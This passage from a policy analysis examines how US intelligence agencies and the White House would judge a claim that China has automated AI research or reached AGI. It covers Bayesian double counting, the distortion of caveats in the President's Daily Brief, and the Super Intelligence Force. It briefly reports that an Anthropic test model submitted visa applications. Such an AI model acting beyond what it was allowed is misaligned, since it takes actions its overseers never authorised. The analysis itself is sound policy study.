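Double counting matters most when a claim is unlikely but alarming, such as that a rival has automated its AI research. Suppose analysts begin with a 5% probability that a Chinese laboratory has done this. They then learn that it has stopped hiring researchers while running more experiments than ever. They think this combination is four times as likely if the research is automated as if it isn't, say 40% against 10%.

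The calculation is easiest with odds. A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. The evidence multiplies the first number by four:

1 : 19 → 4 : 19, which is 4 ÷ 23 ≈ 17%

Next, an intercepted message suggests that the laboratory's managers give research tasks to AI systems overnight. If this is also four times likelier under automation, and independent of the hiring news, the analysts multiply by four again:

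4 : 19 → 16 : 19, which is 16 ÷ 35 ≈ 46%

On ODNI's scale, the judgment has gone from "very unlikely" to "roughly even chance", a likelihood that might well lead a president to order a crash program.

But if both reports come from one boastful manager, who told a recruiter about the hiring freeze and a colleague about the overnight work, the second report adds almost nothing, and the probability should stay near 17%. If the sources overlap only partly, the probability falls somewhere in between. For example, if analysts account for the shared source and judge the message 1.5 times as likely with automation as without it, the odds become 6 to 19, or 24%.

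The starting probability matters just as much.

| Starting probability | After one indicator | After two independent indicators |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 14% |
| 5% | 17% | 46% |
| 20% | 50% | 80% |

All these numbers are invented. With real evidence, an analyst would have to justify the factor of four, and expertise in AI is most useful for this. Someone who has worked at a laboratory might know that companies often stop hiring when they run short of money or decide to spend it on chips. If 20% of laboratories without automation would show the same pattern, the evidence is only twice as likely with automation as without it, and the first report raises the probability from 5% to just under 10%.

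An AI expert might still miss that the two reports came from the same manager. A good intelligence officer would immediately ask whether they had a common source, because agencies have long experience with sources who repeat each other. Judging an AGI claim takes both technical knowledge and skill at checking sources, and a company's engineers usually have only the first.

### Planning without a date

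Given this uncertainty, one option is to study what AGI would do without predicting when it will arrive. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), Jacob Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, then uses "informed speculation" about history and international relations to ask how it would affect the United States and China.

Stokes suggests five ways AGI could change the balance of power: faster economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military abilities, misaligned or uncontrollable systems, and political effects that follow from the rest. Mitre's list for the Senate also includes weapons and loss of control, but Mitre gives more attention to amateurs who could build dangerous weapons with AI's help and to the instability of the AI race, and less to growth and information.

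They agree that inventing AGI wouldn't be enough to win. Stokes says a country would also have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and the system would have to perform valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. Sometimes that might not work. For example, a model that could run a shipyard very well would be of limited use to a navy whose shipyards had no spare steel.

This kind of study is useful because many preparations don't depend on when AGI arrives. Officials can set up a channel for talking to Beijing about AI whether AGI is two years away or twenty. Trump and Xi told their representatives to create one after their meeting in May 2026. But the method can't show how much a government should spend, or how soon, and the CNAS study doesn't claim to answer that. A program that makes sense if AGI is likely within three years could be very wasteful if it is 30 years away.

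Some of its recommendations also depend on the technical judgments it sets aside. Stokes divides the future into four phases: both countries pursue AGI, one is on the cusp, one has it, and both have it. He acknowledges that the phases might blur together if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can observe it arriving. He therefore wants the government to develop a sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and important performance thresholds, something the threat assessments lack.

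Stokes also recommends that the United States hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and prepare to steal the technology if China develops it first. The government would need to know when to act on either plan. If the agencies missed a real Chinese AGI, the plan to steal it would go unused. If they mistook an ordinary model for AGI, perhaps because two reports came from the same boastful manager, the United States could start a confrontation with China, a nuclear power.

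## How do judgments about AI reach the president, and what can distort them?

Only the president could order a plan to stop or steal a Chinese AGI, but a president has no time to read the intercepts and test results behind a judgment that China has AGI. The president would rely on a short written summary, a conversation with an intelligence officer, and what advisers, executives and journalists had said that week.

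### From an analyst's draft to the Oval Office

An analyst at the CIA or another agency usually writes the first draft of an article for the President's Daily Brief. Other agencies comment on the draft, and editors cut it to a page or two. The August 6, 2001 article on Osama bin Laden's wish to attack inside the United States, which the White House later declassified, was about a page and a half long. An intelligence officer presents the finished Brief to the president and answers questions.

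Presidents differ in how often they take intelligence briefings in person. Politico counted 12 in-person briefings for Trump between his inauguration in January 2025 and early May, less than one a week. He may have read the Brief on other days, but reading it without a briefer gives a president no chance to ask how good its sources are.

A decision to use force would normally go to the National Security Council, which the Director of National Intelligence advises by law. Department officials write papers setting out the options, and the meeting often opens with an intelligence briefing. Intelligence officials are supposed to describe the situation without recommending an option. Most of the others at the meeting have a policy to defend, and they can quote whichever parts of the briefing support it.

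Doubts can disappear at every step. The table gives an invented example, in which analysts suspect that a Chinese laboratory has automated its research.

| Stage | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Analyst's draft | The laboratory has probably automated much of its AI research. We have low confidence in this because both reports may come from one manager. |
| Draft after other agencies comment | The same, plus a last paragraph in which the State Department's bureau argues that the manager is boasting |
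| Headline in the Brief | China: Leading Laboratory Automating AI Research |
| Oral briefing | "We think they've probably done it, sir." |
| Options paper for the Council | Because China has automated its AI research, the United States must act soon. |

The options paper in this example ends up presenting a shaky inference as a fact, even though nobody lies, because each person leaves out something that seems less important than the main point.

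Something similar happened before the Iraq war. In 2005, the presidential commission on the intelligence failure found that the president's daily briefs on Iraq's weapons had been more alarming and less nuanced than the flawed National Intelligence Estimate. It blamed their "attention-grabbing headlines and drumbeat of repetition", which made a few sources seem like many. Information that cast doubt on earlier reports didn't always reach the officials who had read them. Senate investigators had also found in 2004 that the public paper accompanying the Estimate dropped phrases such as "we judge".

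A caveat can reach the president intact and still mislead. Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who ran the CIA's estimates office in the 1950s and 1960s, described a 1951 estimate that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65%. A State Department official took the phrase to mean much lower odds, and when Kent asked the colleagues who had approved it, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. ODNI's fixed probability ranges are meant to prevent this, but an officer speaking to the president can easily use a phrase that has no fixed range, such as "a real chance".

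### Rival routes

The agencies compete for the president's attention with people who, unlike intelligence analysts, don't have to state their confidence or mention that anyone disagrees. In July 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump. Days later the company announced that the government would let it resume sales to China of its H20 chip, which Washington had restricted in April. Huang had a commercial interest in those sales and could make his case in person, whatever analysts may have concluded about what the chips would do for Chinese laboratories. Trade talks with Beijing were also under way, so the meeting may not have been decisive.

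Advisers can also bring a company's concerns, or concerns about a company, to the president's staff. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was not usually involved in daily AI policy but was receptive when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what Anthropic's Mythos could do to the financial sector. This helped to reopen the White House's contacts with Anthropic. Bessent's warning may well have been right, but it reached Wiles because a cabinet member she listened to was worried about banks. A warning about Chinese military laboratories might not have had such a cabinet member to raise it with her.

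Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, described two camps. Bessent and Wiles had quietly encouraged some oversight of AI, while David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Emil Michael of the Pentagon were wary of anything that might slow American developers. Intelligence showing that a new model can break into banks helps the first camp, while intelligence showing that China is catching up helps the second.

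The press reaches the president faster than any of these routes. A president may see a television report about a new Chinese model hours before analysts finish testing it, and the analysts then have to correct the impression the report left.

### Jay Clayton and the Super Intelligence Force

Since October 2026, the head of the intelligence community has also led the White House's work on AI policy. Jay Clayton, an attorney and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, came to the intelligence job after Tulsi Gabbard announced on May 22 that she would leave at the end of June, citing her husband's cancer diagnosis. According to PBS's *What to know about Jay Clayton*, members of both parties objected when Trump named Bill Pulte, a housing official with no intelligence experience, as acting director. Trump then nominated Clayton, but an official told Axios that Trump still wanted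 Pulte to wind down ODNI "as much as possible", which would leave Clayton a smaller organisation to run (*Trump picks Jay Clayton for Director of National Intelligence*, 2026).

On October 4 Trump put Clayton in charge of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) listed three other leaders: Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management. The task force reports to Trump and Wiles. Its job is to coordinate federal work on AI so that the United States keeps its lead, and to consult groups ranging from AI companies to religious organisations.

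The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15 (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, this began a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI, ending on February 12, 2027. *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), an agency story based on Wall Street Journal reporting, said the task force would produce a report on AI's risks and opportunities. The announcement of the group did not define its legal powers (IBTimes UK, 2026, *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' to Win AI Race*).

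So far the task force has mostly dealt with American companies. Its first case was an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications, and its leaders warned companies that they wouldn't tolerate "delayed notification" of such incidents. Michael is to build a system for laboratories to report breaches, hacks and other problems. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the voluntary safety accord that AI executives signed in September. Trump calls the accord "morally binding", which leaves unclear what happens to a company that breaks it.

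The members also commissioned the president's science advisers to write a report on AI risk. It will cover three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". China's progress isn't one of them. If the advisers are the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, they include Sacks, who joined the council earlier in the year.

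On December 3 the task force agreed on dates with the six companies that had signed the accord: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments. By December 31 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no binding deadline to finish their work.

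Clayton's two jobs are now quite different. In written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) before his confirmation, he declined to answer a question about the president's powers over domestic groups, saying that giving the president legal counsel would not be his role as director. By mid-October he was chairing a group that, according to Gold (2026) in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, was concentrating on how to use current law to make AI companies behave responsibly. That isn't the same as giving legal advice, but it is very different from coordinating intelligence agencies. Gold found that Clayton was getting mostly good reviews in Washington.

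### How close should intelligence be to policy?

Intelligence officers have argued since the 1940s about whether the same person should both explain a situation and choose what to do about it. In *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* (1949), Kent argued that analysts have to be close enough to policymakers to know what they need, but not so close that they lose their objectivity. He thought too much distance was the greater danger, although people often remember him as an advocate of distance. He mainly wanted to separate the roles, so that the analyst explains the situation and somebody else chooses what to do.

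Robert Gates, a career analyst who later directed the CIA, argued in a 1987 *Foreign Affairs* article that intelligence agencies were not close enough to policymakers and that analysts needed more feedback and direction. A paper is useless to a president if it answers the wrong question, however accurately, or arrives a week after the decision. The risk of a closer relationship came up at Gates's confirmation hearings in 1991, when former colleagues accused him of slanting analysis of the Soviet Union to suit his superiors. He denied it, and the Senate confirmed him.

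History doesn't settle how close intelligence officials should be to policy. In September 1962, Kent's office judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. John McCone, the CIA's director and an active adviser on policy, disagreed. He reasoned that the Soviets wouldn't have sent so many anti-aircraft missiles unless they had something valuable to protect. A spy plane photographed the nuclear missiles the next month. McCone's closeness to policy hadn't stopped him from seeing what the more detached analysts missed, though it wasn't what made him right.

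When colleagues know that an intelligence chief wants a particular policy, they may discount even accurate reports. William Casey, Ronald Reagan's CIA director, promoted the secret sale of arms to Iran while his agency was supplying intelligence about the country. Secretary of State George Shultz told Congress in 1987 that he had come to doubt the objectivity of some of the intelligence he received.

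By Gates's standard, Clayton's double role has advantages. He knows which AI decisions are coming, so he can ask the agencies to collect the intelligence those decisions require. He reports to Trump and Wiles on AI, so an awkward finding should be less likely to stall before reaching them. He also meets the companies that build American models, so he is unusually well placed to supply the American side of the comparison, which Estimates usually leave out.

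Kent's worry applies most strongly when intelligence shows that the task force's policy is failing. Suppose the NSA discovers that Chinese hackers have copied the parameters of a model from a company that had kept all its promises under the accord. Clayton would have to tell Trump that an arrangement he helps run hadn't protected the model. He might do so at once, but an official in that position would be tempted to ask for more evidence first, and a subordinate might soften the report before it reached him.

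Kupor told Curi that there was "no daylight between the president and anyone else" on the need to win. A policy team can reasonably want such agreement, but an intelligence chief sometimes has to tell the president that he is wrong, which is harder for a member of the team.

Clayton's role may also affect what companies disclose. A laboratory that has to report an embarrassing breach might say less if it thinks the information will go to intelligence agencies as well as regulators. The new portfolio, which DiMolfetta described as covering broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, also takes time that Clayton needs as director to notice when two intelligence agencies disagree about China.

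One partial remedy would be for someone else, such as the chair of the National Intelligence Council, to present the intelligence whenever the task force discusses foreign AI. The Council's members could also have a guaranteed way to send dissents to the president and the congressional committees. But the director can dismiss them, as a recent dismissal showed.

### What happened to the Council's leaders

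In March 2025 Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, an 18th-century law, to deport people accused of belonging to the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. He asserted in his proclamation that the gang was acting at the direction of Venezuela's government. The National Intelligence Council judged in an April 7 memorandum, which ODNI later released, that Venezuela's government probably had no policy of cooperating with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States. The FBI partly dissented because it thought some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members migrate.

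Emails later published by the New York Times show that Gabbard's acting chief of staff had asked for the document to be rewritten so that it could not be "used against the DNI or POTUS". The analysts kept their central judgment. In May Gabbard removed the Council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence, but Democrats in Congress saw the dismissals as punishment for an unwelcome finding.

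The public evidence doesn't prove why Gabbard dismissed the Council's leaders, but the emails are strong evidence of pressure to change the text. The timing of the dismissals would worry anyone about to write something the president won't like. The Council would be responsible for an Estimate on Chinese AGI, and its analysts now know that a careful judgment with a recorded dissent did not protect their leaders from dismissal.

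In a second case, an early Defense Intelligence Agency assessment suggested that the US bombing of Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 had delayed Iran's program by only months, while Trump insisted that it had destroyed the sites. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired the agency's director, Jeffrey Kruse, in August without giving a detailed public reason. Gabbard had also asked the Justice Department in July to consider prosecuting officials over the 2017 assessment of Russian election interference. The US Senate's intelligence bill for 2027 contains one section on analytic standards and another on notification when the government refers current or former intelligence employees for prosecution.

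These pressures can push judgments in different directions. An analyst who fears missing a Chinese breakthrough has a reason to exaggerate the danger, since people remember a failure to warn longer than a false alarm. Agencies and companies that want money for AI have the same incentive. An analyst who knows the president wants to reach a trade agreement with Beijing or sell it more chips may prefer to play the danger down.

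The task force aims to keep America in the lead, so it has an incentive to welcome evidence of Chinese progress, because that evidence supports moving faster. It also reportedly aims to prevent overregulation, which makes evidence that American models are dangerous less welcome. A president could therefore hear too much about how close China is and too little about the risk of both countries losing control of their systems. The public record doesn't show that this has happened.

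### "Super intelligence" in an intelligence report

Trump's September order on the term "super intelligence" also makes it harder to write a clear warning. AI researchers use the phrase to mean a system far better than people at nearly everything, and *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) contrasted the president's usage with that original meaning. IBTimes UK reported that officials had 60 days to propose a legal definition.

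Under the order, the sentence "China will probably deploy super intelligence across its armed forces by 2028" could mean that clerks will use chatbots and drones will recognise tanks, which is already close to certain. A president who remembers the older meaning of "super intelligence" might think China is about to field machines that can outthink every American general.

The confusion can also hide a real warning. If every paper on face recognition has "super intelligence" in its title, a paper about a system that does surpass human researchers will be hard to tell apart from the others. Analysts can avoid much of the problem by describing what a system does, for example that it "designs and runs AI experiments for a month without human help". However, these descriptions are longer, and editors cut words from the Brief.

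### If a rival seemed close to AGI

In 2025 President Trump had to judge how close Iran was to a dangerous technology, nuclear weapons, and decide whether to attack. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, had told Congress in March that the agencies did not believe Iran was building a nuclear weapon. When a reporter brought this up in June, Trump said he didn't care what she had said and that he thought Iran was very close to having one. Gabbard then said that Iran could produce a weapon within weeks to months if it decided to. This is compatible with her earlier statement, which was about whether Iran was building a weapon, not how quickly it could. Days later, American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites.

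"Close to AGI" has the same ambiguity and several others. It could mean that a laboratory has enough chips to build AGI, that its leaders have ordered the attempt, or that a system already does most of the laboratory's research. Inspectors had at least measured Iran's enriched uranium, but an American president would have no comparable measurement of a secret Chinese model.

Experts can disagree widely even on a well-defined question. In spring 2011 Barack Obama's advisers gave him probabilities from about 40% to 95% that bin Laden was living in a particular house in Pakistan. Michael Morell, then the CIA's deputy director, put it at 60%. He told Obama that much of the spread came from past experience, because people who had lived through the Iraq intelligence failure were more cautious. Obama concluded that the odds were about even and ordered the raid. Bin Laden was there, but that doesn't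 show that 95% was the right estimate.

A probability also isn't enough to decide whether to attack. Call the probability that the rival is really close to AGI *p*, the chance that an attack would stop it *s*, the harm this would prevent *H*, and the cost of the attack *C*, including deaths and the risk of nuclear war. On this very simple view, an attack could be justified only if:

p × s × H > C

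Suppose an attack has a 30% chance of working.

| Harm prevented, compared with the cost of attacking | Lowest probability that could justify an attack |
|---|---|
| 3 times | None, even if the president were certain |
| 5 times | 67% |
| 10 times | 33% |

The numbers are invented to illustrate when the agencies' wording matters. "Likely" covers 55 to 80%. No probability in that range would be high enough in the first row, and any would be high enough in the last. In the middle row, the president would need to know whether "likely" meant 60% or 75%.

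The agencies might be able to supply parts of this calculation by identifying the laboratory's main site, estimating a range for the number of chips it has, and finding out whether it had stored copies of the model elsewhere. Such copies would make *s* very small. The agencies have no good way to measure *H*, because nobody has seen how AGI affects the balance of power. Their estimate of *p* could depend on two or three sources and on the advice of American companies that compete with the laboratory.

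A president could get more from the briefing by asking how many independent sources there are, which agency disagrees and why, and what new evidence the agencies could collect in the next month. If the only source is one manager in Beijing, there is a strong case for waiting, though waiting would be a serious mistake if the manager was telling the truth.
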